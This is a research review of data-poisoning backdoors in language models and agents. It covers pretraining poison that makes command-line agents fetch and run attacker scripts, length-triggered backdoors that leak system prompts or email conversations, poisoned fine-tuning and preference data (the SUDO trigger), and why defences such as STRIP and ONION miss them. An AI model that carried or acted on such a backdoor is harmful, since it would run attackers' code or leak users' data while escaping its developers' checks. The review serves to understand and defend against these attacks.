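*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tests the survival of a more dangerous behaviour than gibberish. The attacker wants a command-line agent, a model whose output the computer runs as commands, to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time without altering the model again.

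The researchers trained Qwen3-style models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three steps: fine-tuning on a mixture of general and command-line examples, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with automatically checkable answers.

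They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the company name Anthropic, which could occur on Anthropic's machines without the attacker putting it there.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and gives the command, much like the poison of Zhang and colleagues. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note on a software change, stating that the trigger calls for the command. Declarations worked far better, reaching 92.7% on the study's main measure with the file-path trigger and the largest model, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations.

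The study's headline figure of "roughly 92%" comes from that 92.7%, which is a Pass@32 score. The researchers drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The share of individual responses that contained the command, Pass@1, was 50.9%. The table gives both measures for declarations, averaged over three seeds, after all post-training.

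| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, per response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but Pass@32 exaggerates the risk of any single request and is hard to compare with the other studies' success rates. Repeated attempts also help less than they would if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command. In that case, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The actual figure for the rare string is 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts.

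Clean models never produced the command. Poisoned models almost never did so on the trigger-free tests, which covered ordinary shell tasks, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests. However, the file-path tests used requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural, while the rare-string tests excluded such requests. The trigger-free tests did not repeat the setup requests with a different company's path, so some of the large gap between the two triggers may come from the type of request.

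Success rose with model size on average, but chance also had a large effect. With the file-path trigger, Pass@32 for the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three seeds. For the largest model, it ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%.

### Does the count matter, or the rate?

The 2026 study gives most of its results as rates, which can be converted to document counts. At a rate of 0.01%, 50,000 poisoned documents made up 10 million tokens, so each had about 200 tokens, roughly an eighth of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The full rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues used a random string of only 256 bytes in each gibberish document, so theirs probably had a few hundred tokens at most.

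| Experiment | Share of corpus | Poison tokens | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | Several thousand (estimate) | Clear effect after post-training |
| Same | 0.0001% | 100,000 | Several hundred (estimate) | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, largest model | 0.00016% | 420,000 | 250 | Success before post-training |
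| Same | 0.00006% | 168,000 | 100 | Failure before post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, rare string, largest model | 0.1% | 100,000,000 | About 500,000 | 20.0% (any of 32), one seed |
| Same | 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.8% (any of 32), one seed |
| Same | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% (any of 32), one seed |
| Same model, file-path trigger | 0.00005% | 50,000 | 250 | 0%, one seed |

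The two gibberish studies found fairly similar thresholds when the poison is measured in tokens. The threshold lies between 100,000 and 1 million tokens in one study and between 168,000 and 420,000 in the other. The studies used different models and corpora, and only Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

The agent backdoor needs far more poison than the gibberish one. With about 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the total that was enough for gibberish, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of responses overall. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run, at every size tested and with both triggers. The 250-document result therefore holds for one simple behaviour, measured before post-training, in models of up to 13 billion weights, and the popular claim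 that 250 documents can backdoor a model of any size is too broad.

The 2026 results don't refute the narrower claim that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given behaviour stays about the same as the corpus grows. Testing that claim would take a fixed number of poisoned documents, corpora of different sizes, and enough seeds to average out chance. The study's closest test was three runs, each with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger. Pass@32 after all post-training was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle model on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poisoning rate explains that order. The middle model also scored higher here than the 4.0% it averaged with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the rate. Each run used a single seed, so chance probably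 accounts for much of the difference.

The number of poisoned samples is still a better starting point for defending a corpus than their share of the data. There is strong evidence that the number matters more for gibberish, language switching and the fine-tuning attacks, and defenders cannot rely on a growing corpus to dilute the poison. But the number needed to produce one behaviour is a poor guide to the number needed for another.

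### What clean post-training removes

The studies suggest that post-training is best at removing behaviour that it directly trains against. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the jailbreak backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did not survive it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean DPO also deactivated a harmful-compliance backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

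Souly and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind in an appendix. They trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed only about 100 such examples. This test favours the defender, because someone who doesn't know about a backdoor is unlikely to have training data that counteracts it so directly.

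The gibberish, prompt-leakage and malicious-command attacks all survived post-training at least in part, perhaps because ordinary post-training data contains little to correct them. In the 2026 study, clean fine-tuning increased the measured success of the attack. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, average pass@32 rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and that fine-tuning taught it the format without removing the backdoor. DPO then changed little, and reinforcement learning weakened the backdoor modestly at most.

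The wording of the poison may matter as much as the behaviour. With the same trigger, command and post-training, poison that stated the rule survived, while poison that demonstrated the behaviour nearly vanished. Zhang and colleagues wrote their jailbreak poison as demonstrations, so its failure leaves open whether stating the rule would have worked better. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors outlasted safety training, especially in larger models, though Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning and not during pretraining.

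### Poison that never contains the target text

In all of these attacks, the corpus contains examples or descriptions of the behaviour the attacker wants, so a defender who guessed the trigger or the response could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to associate a secret prompt with a secret response even when neither sequence appears in the corpus.

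Their method, which they call indirect data poisoning, works on the updates that text causes in training. For any passage, one can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that passage more likely. The attacker first trains a model of their own and computes the gradient for the secret response following the secret prompt. They then search for other text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

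cos(∇ log p(y | x), ∇ log p(z))

where x is the secret prompt, y is the secret response, z is the poison, and the gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. A model that later trains on z will change much as it would have if it had trained on the secret itself.

Text consists of separate tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts. Bouaziz and colleagues instead optimise a probability distribution over tokens at each position, then sample the poison from those distributions. They tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, using random tokens for both the secret prompt and the secret response.

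The test checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token would pass about 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, the probability of matching the secrets so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. This is overwhelming evidence that the poison affected the model, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be among the top 20 and still rarely appear in the output.

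In one experiment, the poison made up 0.003% of the 360-million-weight model's 5 billion tokens, or about 150,000 tokens. That was nearly 300 passages, divided among four secrets. The number of passages was small, as it was for gibberish, but the task was also much narrower because each secret response was a single token. Putting the secrets directly into the corpus still worked better.

Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data, and it would be awkward for an attacker to use. The attacker must know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and have the resources to train a model. Poison made with one size of model worked on other sizes, but only within the same model family. The poison reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every passage as low quality.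 An ordinary quality filter would therefore currently catch it, although searching a corpus for the attacker's target would miss it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secrets survive post-training.

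## Poisoning the examples used for fine-tuning

Bouaziz and colleagues had to train a model to find text that would push another model towards a secret response. An attacker who can write fine-tuning examples has a much easier job. Each example consists of a prompt and the developer's preferred answer, so the attacker can write the answer they want the model to give.

Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors or download them from public hubs, so an attacker could supply some of them. Fine-tuning datasets are also small. A hundred planted examples would make up about 0.2% of the 52,000 in Alpaca. The small size helps the defender too, because a team willing to pay for the time could read every example.

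### From a poisoned pair to a conditional rule

Suppose an attacker wants a shopping assistant to recommend one brand of kettle, but only to hotels, which buy in bulk. In a poisoned pair, the prompt is a hotel manager's question about kettles and the answer names the brand. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise a total loss over the clean and poisoned pairs together:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x) − Σ log p(y\* | x\*)

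The first sum is over the clean pairs, with prompt x and answer y, and the second is over the poisoned pairs, with prompt x\* and the attacker's answer y\*. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to an answer in the data, including the attacker's answers.

From the poisoned pairs alone, the model could learn to recommend the brand to hotels, to all businesses, or to anyone who asks about kettles. Either of the broader rules would soon expose the attack, but the attacker can rule them out by adding matched clean pairs, which resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. If households and hospitals ask about kettles and get balanced comparisons, the model can fit all the examples only by making its answer depend on whether the customer is a hotel. A reviewer would have no reason to object to the matched pairs, since their answers are correct.

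Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned, in contrast to malicious code. The instruction exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, so a virus scanner has no program to detect.

Matched pairs don't always work at the first attempt. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) wanted a backdoor that would activate only if a prompt began with a certain two-letter token and exceeded a certain length. They mixed 3,000 clean examples with 300 that met both conditions and had the attacker's answer. They also included 300 examples with only the token and 300 with only the length, all with normal answers. The model still began to respond to the token in prompts that were too short, because a rare token is a much clearer signal than length. The researchers fixed this by adding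 more normal examples close to the length limit.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security firm AISLE, applies the same idea to coding models. The trigger was the project the model was working on, and contrasting examples from similar projects kept it narrow. AISLE reports that one small round of fine-tuning each gave the same outcome in all five open-weight models tested. It found such concept triggers harder to train than fixed strings, because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn the wrong one, but defenders have no string to search for. This demonstration on the company's own blog is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

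### A hundred examples, and the question of model size

The early experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that about 100 poisoned examples could change how a model treated a chosen name or phrase, for instance by making it label text as negative when the phrase appeared. Larger models were easier to poison. Wan and colleagues considered ending training sooner, known as early stopping, as a defence. It can help only if the model learns its legitimate task before it learns the poisoned behaviour, and it may leave the model worse at that task.

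*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2024) compared small and large versions of several open models. In most model families, the larger versions were more susceptible to poisoning. Google's Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend, so size alone can't explain the results.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Wen and colleagues poisoned four sizes of Gemma-3, the next generation of the same family, from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time at every size. Size therefore gave no protection within this range, but the results give little evidence of how vulnerability changes with size, because they used enough poison to bring every model near the maximum. A test with far fewer poisoned examples could show whether the larger versions learn the backdoor sooner.

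The 2026 pretraining study of command-line agents did find that attacks were more successful on larger models, though results varied widely between seeds. There is therefore no good reason to expect a larger model to resist poisoned fine-tuning data, but there is at least one counterexample to the claim that vulnerability always grows with size.

### A backdoor triggered by length

The main attack in *MetaBackdoor* needs no special word in the prompt. Its trigger is the number of tokens.

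A transformer, the design behind most language models, has no built-in way to represent word order, so it needs extra information about position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information also indicates roughly how long a prompt is, and fine-tuning can link that length to a behaviour.

The attacker here supplies examples to someone else's fine-tuning. They can't choose the training settings or touch the finished model, but they know the data format and can estimate how the model's tokenizer will count a prompt. Wen and colleagues tested three forms of the trigger, where L(x) is the length of prompt x in tokens:

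- **Threshold:** L(x) ≥ τ, so every prompt of at least τ tokens activates the backdoor.
- **Band:** τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂.
- **Exact:** L(x) = τ.

The basic test used AG News, a set of news articles that a model must sort into four topics. The poison consisted of ordinary articles of the right length, relabelled with the attacker's topic. With 300 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was above 96% for all three triggers on four open models. With 90 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 91.4%. An unpoisoned model picks the attacker's topic 25% of the time, since there are four topics.

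Accuracy on articles outside the trigger range barely changed. The 4-billion-weight version of Gemma-3 scored 91.7% when clean and 91.0% with an exact-length backdoor. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 5.6 percentage points, which a developer might notice.

Ninety examples is still about 3% of a training set with 3,000 clean ones. The same number might work in a much larger set, since the number needed grew very little with dataset size in the fine-tuning tests of Souly and colleagues. However, their clean data rarely contained the trigger, whereas a large fine-tuning set is likely to contain many long prompts with correct answers.

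Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such conflicting examples by adding up to 100 clean ones that met the length condition. With 100 of them, the success rate fell to 78.1% for the exact trigger and 86.7% for the band, while the threshold trigger still succeeded 94.9% of the time. If this test used the standard 300 poisoned examples, they still outnumbered the conflicting ones three to one. In a dataset of 50,000 varied conversations, the conflicting examples could easily outnumber the poisoned ones, and the attacker would probably need more than 90 poisoned examples.

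### Whether the model really measures length

Longer articles might differ from shorter ones in ways unrelated to position, so Wen and colleagues changed the position information without changing the text. They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and numbered the tokens as if they were further apart. With normal numbering, the model chose the attacker's topic for 24.2% of the articles, which is what chance would produce. Doubling the spacing raised this to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

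Moving every token's position by the same amount had no effect, and neither did adding blank tokens that the model was set to ignore. The backdoor therefore depends on the distances between the tokens the model attends to. These tests are much better evidence for this than the success rates alone, because the words were the same in every version.

However, the model learns the length limit only approximately. In another test, a backdoor with a trigger length of 64 tokens made the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. The model revealed these instructions 15% of the time when the prompt was 60 tokens long, and every time at 67 or more. A user whose prompt was slightly shorter than the trigger length could therefore discover the backdoor by accident.

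The poisoned examples for this attack used only ten common system prompts, yet the model learned to copy any system prompt it was given, including random strings of characters. Backdoors don't always generalise this well. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, fine-tuning alone didn't produce a universal backdoor, one that works for any harmful request.

### Activation without an attacker

Most triggers work only if someone inserts them into the model's input, but a conversation can cross a length threshold simply by continuing. Wen and colleagues call this kind of trigger a "time bomb". They trained a model to respond when the conversation reaches the threshold with a request to email the conversation to an outsider.

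| Conversation length | Trials | Request contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 75% |

The 75% comes from 24 successes in 32 trials, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a success if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation, and they didn't assume that an application would send every email the model generated. They describe the result as a proof of concept. An application that asks the user before sending anything would block this version of the attack if the user read the request.

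The backdoor also partly survived further training. After the researchers fine-tuned the prompt-leaking model on clean news classification, it still leaked its instructions in about 40% of triggered cases. News classification doesn't directly train a model against leaking its system prompt. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so the accuracy score didn't reveal the backdoor.

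### Why content filters find nothing

A content filter checks the user's prompt for suspicious content, such as a rare token or an invisible character. When the trigger is the prompt's length, the text itself is ordinary, and cutting a few harmless sentences would make the model behave normally.

The trigger is also invisible in the training data, but anyone reading it can see the attacker's answers. Wen and colleagues argue that a batch this small would largely escape statistical checks, but they didn't test any. A person reading the prompt-leak examples would see an assistant reciting its private instructions for no apparent reason. Someone checking the news examples could notice the wrong topic labels, though a few might pass for ordinary mistakes.

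They did test three existing defences, which act after training:

- **ONION** deletes tokens that make a text harder to predict, on the theory that a trigger will look out of place. At its most aggressive setting, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 90.5%. Even that came from shortening the average text from 100 tokens to 89.9, which took some below the threshold.
- **BAIT** probes a model for an answer that it produces with unusual confidence. It flagged none of the models with a threshold backdoor. It didn't flag any clean models either.
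- **STRIP** mixes a prompt with random text many times over and measures how much the model's first output token varies. A triggered prompt should keep producing the same token. STRIP worked only when the added text happened to push the prompt past the trigger length.

STRIP measures variation by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share of the outputs. Each mixture added about 60 tokens to the prompt, and the trigger length was 90 tokens. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one, so STRIP found nothing unusual. For prompts of 65 to 70 tokens, it was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in the clean one, a difference that would reveal that the model has a backdoor. But these prompts were harmless until STRIP lengthened them, so the defence would also flag innocent users. If the trigger required an exact length, the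 added text could overshoot it and hide the attack.

The attacker didn't have to adapt to any of these defences, because they look for other signs. A defender who knows about length triggers can test for them simply by asking the same question at several lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends this to companies and gives 500 and 5,000 tokens as an example. The test would find a threshold trigger fairly easily, but would find an exact trigger only if the tester landed on or very near the right length.

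### Poisoned examples for coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent can do harm before anyone reads the output. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team, examines attacks through post-training. It describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

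A fine-tuning example for an agent is often a record of a whole task, with many commands and their results. An attacker can therefore put a malicious command among useful ones, and the task may still succeed. An automatic check that tests only whether the final code works would accept the example.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) shows how researchers can test attacks on such agents. It uses two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. A much larger model from the same family produces the task records. The researchers fine-tune the two smaller models on about 15,000 coding tasks, then train them with reinforcement learning. They run the models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results.

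The attacker in *Kerkoporta* aims either to receive a copy of every command run on the machine or to gain remote access to it. *Kerkoporta* measures stealth by comparing the backdoored model with a clean one on two sets of ordinary coding tasks. This comparison matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, since a developer choosing between agents will probably look first at how many tasks they complete.

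### Supplying data or publishing a model

A data supplier contributes examples to a training run that the developer controls. The supplier doesn't know what other data the developer will use and usually can't test the result. The training settings alone can make a large difference to an attack's success, as Souly and colleagues found with the learning rate.

A publisher who trains a model and offers it for download can choose every setting, add as many matched pairs as they like, and keep trying until the backdoor works. But the people who download the model may fine-tune it again.

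| Work | Attacker's position | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Data supplier | Some fine-tuning examples |
| Wen and colleagues | Data supplier | Some fine-tuning examples |
| AISLE | Model publisher | The whole fine-tuning run |
| Minnich and colleagues | Either | A dataset or a checkpoint |

An attacker who can edit a model's weights may not need poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports on Lazarus, a separate Microsoft project from the same week as *Trained to betray*. The researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft says it has not seen criminals use the technique.

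Microsoft's advice on Lazarus includes comparing each checkpoint with its stated base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas the Lazarus edits make large changes in a few places. The comparison would probably be much less useful against poisoned examples, because a model learns from those through ordinary fine-tuning. The rest of the advice applies however the backdoor got there. It includes giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

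Criminals have already distributed harmful models through public model-sharing sites, though by a simpler method. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five models that the security firm malspark found on one such site, Hugging Face. The attackers had altered the chat templates, which a program applies to every prompt, so that the models would produce malicious commands. The models didn't learn this behaviour from data, so the attack isn't data poisoning, despite the headline. Replacing the template would stop the commands, but it wouldn't remove a learned backdoor.

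The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026, but a download did not necessarily infect a computer. Two of the models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads and contained a hidden program for taking over Windows machines. The attackers did not add the template that launches this program until 26 November, so most people who downloaded those two models probably received the program without the template.

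## Poisoning human preference data

An annotator of preference data has less power than someone who writes fine-tuning examples, who can choose the exact answer the model learns, because a model writes the answers the annotator compares. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023; presented at ICLR 2024) tested whether a dishonest annotator could still plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Developers have since replaced the models they used, but several later studies build on their attack.

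### The dishonest annotator

The attack follows the way Anthropic collected preference data in 2022. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from a model and chose one. To collect data on harmlessness, annotators asked for harmful things and chose the safer answer. The attacker also asks for harmful things, but adds a trigger to the end of the prompt and chooses the more harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr's usual trigger was the word SUDO, taken from a command that gives a computer user full control.

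The developer then trains a reward model on all the pairs. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected))

where p is the prompt, r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the score of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one. The attacker wants the reward model to rank ordinary pairs correctly and triggered pairs the wrong way round:

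r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

In the second stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model itself. The model writes new answers to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to increase

E[r(p, x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is an answer written by the model, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The KL term measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Rando and Tramèr also included a term that preserves the model's general abilities. If the reward model has learned the backdoor, harmful answers to triggered prompts score well, and PPO should make them more likely.

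### How much poison each stage needs

Rando and Tramèr altered Anthropic's existing harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 comparisons, because hiring annotators would have cost too much. They added the trigger to the prompts of randomly chosen comparisons and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. The table shows how often each reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

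| Share poisoned | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

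A clean reward model agrees with the annotators only about three-quarters of the time. If the trigger reversed every ranking, the smaller model's accuracy would fall to about 27%, so poisoning 5% of the comparisons produces an almost complete reversal. With 0.5% poisoned, or 212 comparisons, the harmful answer scored higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

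The language model was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr trained both sizes with PPO, using the smaller reward models, and tested them on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers for harm. The backdoor appeared in both sizes when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, and was stronger at 10%. One annotator in a team of twenty could supply 5% of the data, but would have to poison every comparison.

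Two changes lowered the required poisoning rate to 3%. One was running PPO over the data twice, although the backdoor was then weaker than with 5% poisoning and a single pass. The other was poisoning only prompts about murder, which produced a backdoor that worked well on that topic but had limited effect on other harmful topics.

### Why the second stage resists

During PPO, the attacker controls neither the answers the language model writes nor the scores they receive. The attack depends on the model sometimes writing a harmful answer to a triggered prompt and the reward model then scoring it highly. If the model always refuses, PPO has no harmful answers to reinforce.

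More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings and by putting more triggered prompts into the second stage, since the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. The experiments don't separate these effects. The reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts hardly changed when the share of poisoned data rose from 4% to 5%, so the threshold may be less sharp than it looks. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training resists poisoning because human annotators often disagree, so any method that works on their labels has to tolerate errors.

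### Why the backdoor works on new prompts

When the attack succeeded, it worked on harmful requests that were not in the training data. Rando and Tramèr also trained models by fine-tuning alone, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and those models did not learn a universal backdoor.

The difference probably comes from what each method reinforces. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce particular harmful answers to particular prompts. In PPO, the model generates many answers, and the reward model scores the more harmful ones higher whenever the trigger is present. The model can therefore increase its reward across prompts by learning to comply whenever the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr hypothesise this kind of generalisation, and their fine-tuning comparison supports it but doesn't prove it.

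Fine-tuning has since produced such a backdoor in other conditions. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate above 90% on triggered prompts and close to zero on others. Souly and colleagues planted a harmful-compliance backdoor with at most a few dozen fine-tuning examples. The failure Rando and Tramèr saw may therefore have had more to do with their models and the short, often evasive answers in their data than with fine-tuning in general.

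### What the result depends on

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO, as Anthropic did. With fresh prompts, the trigger would probably never appear during PPO, so the model would not be trained to respond to it. They also assume that nobody checks the labels. They mention the simple precaution of having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. An honest second annotator would usually choose the safer answer despite the trigger, which would teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants.

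Looking for harmful prompts would not help find the poisoned examples, since harmlessness data is supposed to contain such prompts. Using previously collected data may also have made the attack look weaker than it is. An attacker taking part in live data collection could choose prompts that suited the model under attack, but here other models had already written the answers.

The published sample answers raise doubt about whether the attack is stealthy. When harmful prompts lacked the trigger, models trained with 10% poisoned data answered with only dots. A reward model trained to detect harm can score such answers well, but a user would soon notice them. Even the clean models sometimes replied only "Sorry, what?", and Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their PPO training was fragile. They released the poisoned models, and *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find the triggers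 in models of this kind.

### Preference training without a reward model

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, also has no stage in which the language model writes new answers. It uses the same loss as a reward model, but replaces the score r with

r(p, x) = β × log(π(x | p) / π₀(x | p))

DPO compares how likely an answer is under the model in training and under the model it started from, so a mislabelled pair changes the language model directly. If the two-stage process protects PPO, an attack on DPO should need less poisoned data.

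Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same Anthropic data with LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion weights. When they poisoned random pairs, the attack on DPO needed about 4% to 5% of the pairs, about the same as the attack on PPO. Removing the reward model did not make the random attack easier, so the two-stage process can't be the whole explanation for the resistance.

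Their better-known result is that 0.5% can be enough, but only for a much more powerful attacker. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then calculates how much more that training raised r for the chosen answer than for the rejected one in each pair. The attacker then poisons the pairs with the largest gaps, because reversing those labels does the most to undo what clean training teaches. An annotator who sees only their own share of the data could not do this.

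GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the LLaMA-2 model's answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the pairs selected in this way, the average rating was 2.09 after two passes over the data and 3.42 after five. With 4% selected at random, the averages were 2.45 and 3.43, so the two attacks were about equally strong after five passes. Selecting the 4% in the same way as the 0.5%, instead of at random, raised the average after two passes from 2.45 to 4.18.

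An attacker without access to the victim's model could use another model to choose the pairs, but this works only if the same pairs matter for both models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while LLaMA-2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried swapping labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful in general. Even when they selected which pairs to swap, this took about 25% of the data, which they consider impractical.

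None of the three kinds of filter tested, which look for unusual internal representations, gradients or loss, removed the poison reliably. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the specially selected poison but did not work well against randomly chosen poison.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods: identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Baumann questions the robustness of all four.

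### A comparison of 22 models

In the broadest comparison, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models on poisoned preference data. In one attack, they rewrote the better answer in 3% of Anthropic's pairs to mention a brand or a political subject, and added a trigger to the prompt. Unlike Rando and Tramèr's annotator, this attacker can edit answers. In the other attack, they added the trigger to 5% of a second dataset, UltraFeedback, and swapped the labels to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions.

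The success of the first attack varied widely between models. The trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by an average of 81.9 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b, but by only 0.67 points in Yi-1.5-9b. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the version with 14 billion weights, and 54 for the largest. Rando and Tramèr had found no difference between the two model sizes they tested.

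Some of the models that looked resistant may just have responded poorly to the trigger, the common question "What do you think?" With that trigger and Tesla as the target, the figure for Llama-3-8b was 5.6 points, compared with 96.6 when the trigger was SUDO. Ordinary phrases can also work if they are out of place. For example, "energy saving mode" gave 93.6. A low score in the main comparison is thus weak evidence that a model is safe from this attack.

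Fu and colleagues also compared five training methods on LLaMA-2, this time swapping labels to reduce helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured attack success as the average drop, in points, in the score given by an independent reward model.

| Method | Attack success | Change without the trigger, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 8.5 |
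| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 9.0 |

IPO resisted the attack best, but its helpfulness score also changed most when the trigger was absent. Although rDPO is designed to cope with mislabelled data, it was barely more resistant than ordinary DPO. Accidental labelling errors are scattered across the data and partly cancel out, whereas the attacker's labels all push training in the same direction whenever the trigger appears.

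The effect of the poisoning rate followed a simple curve. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, it was

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

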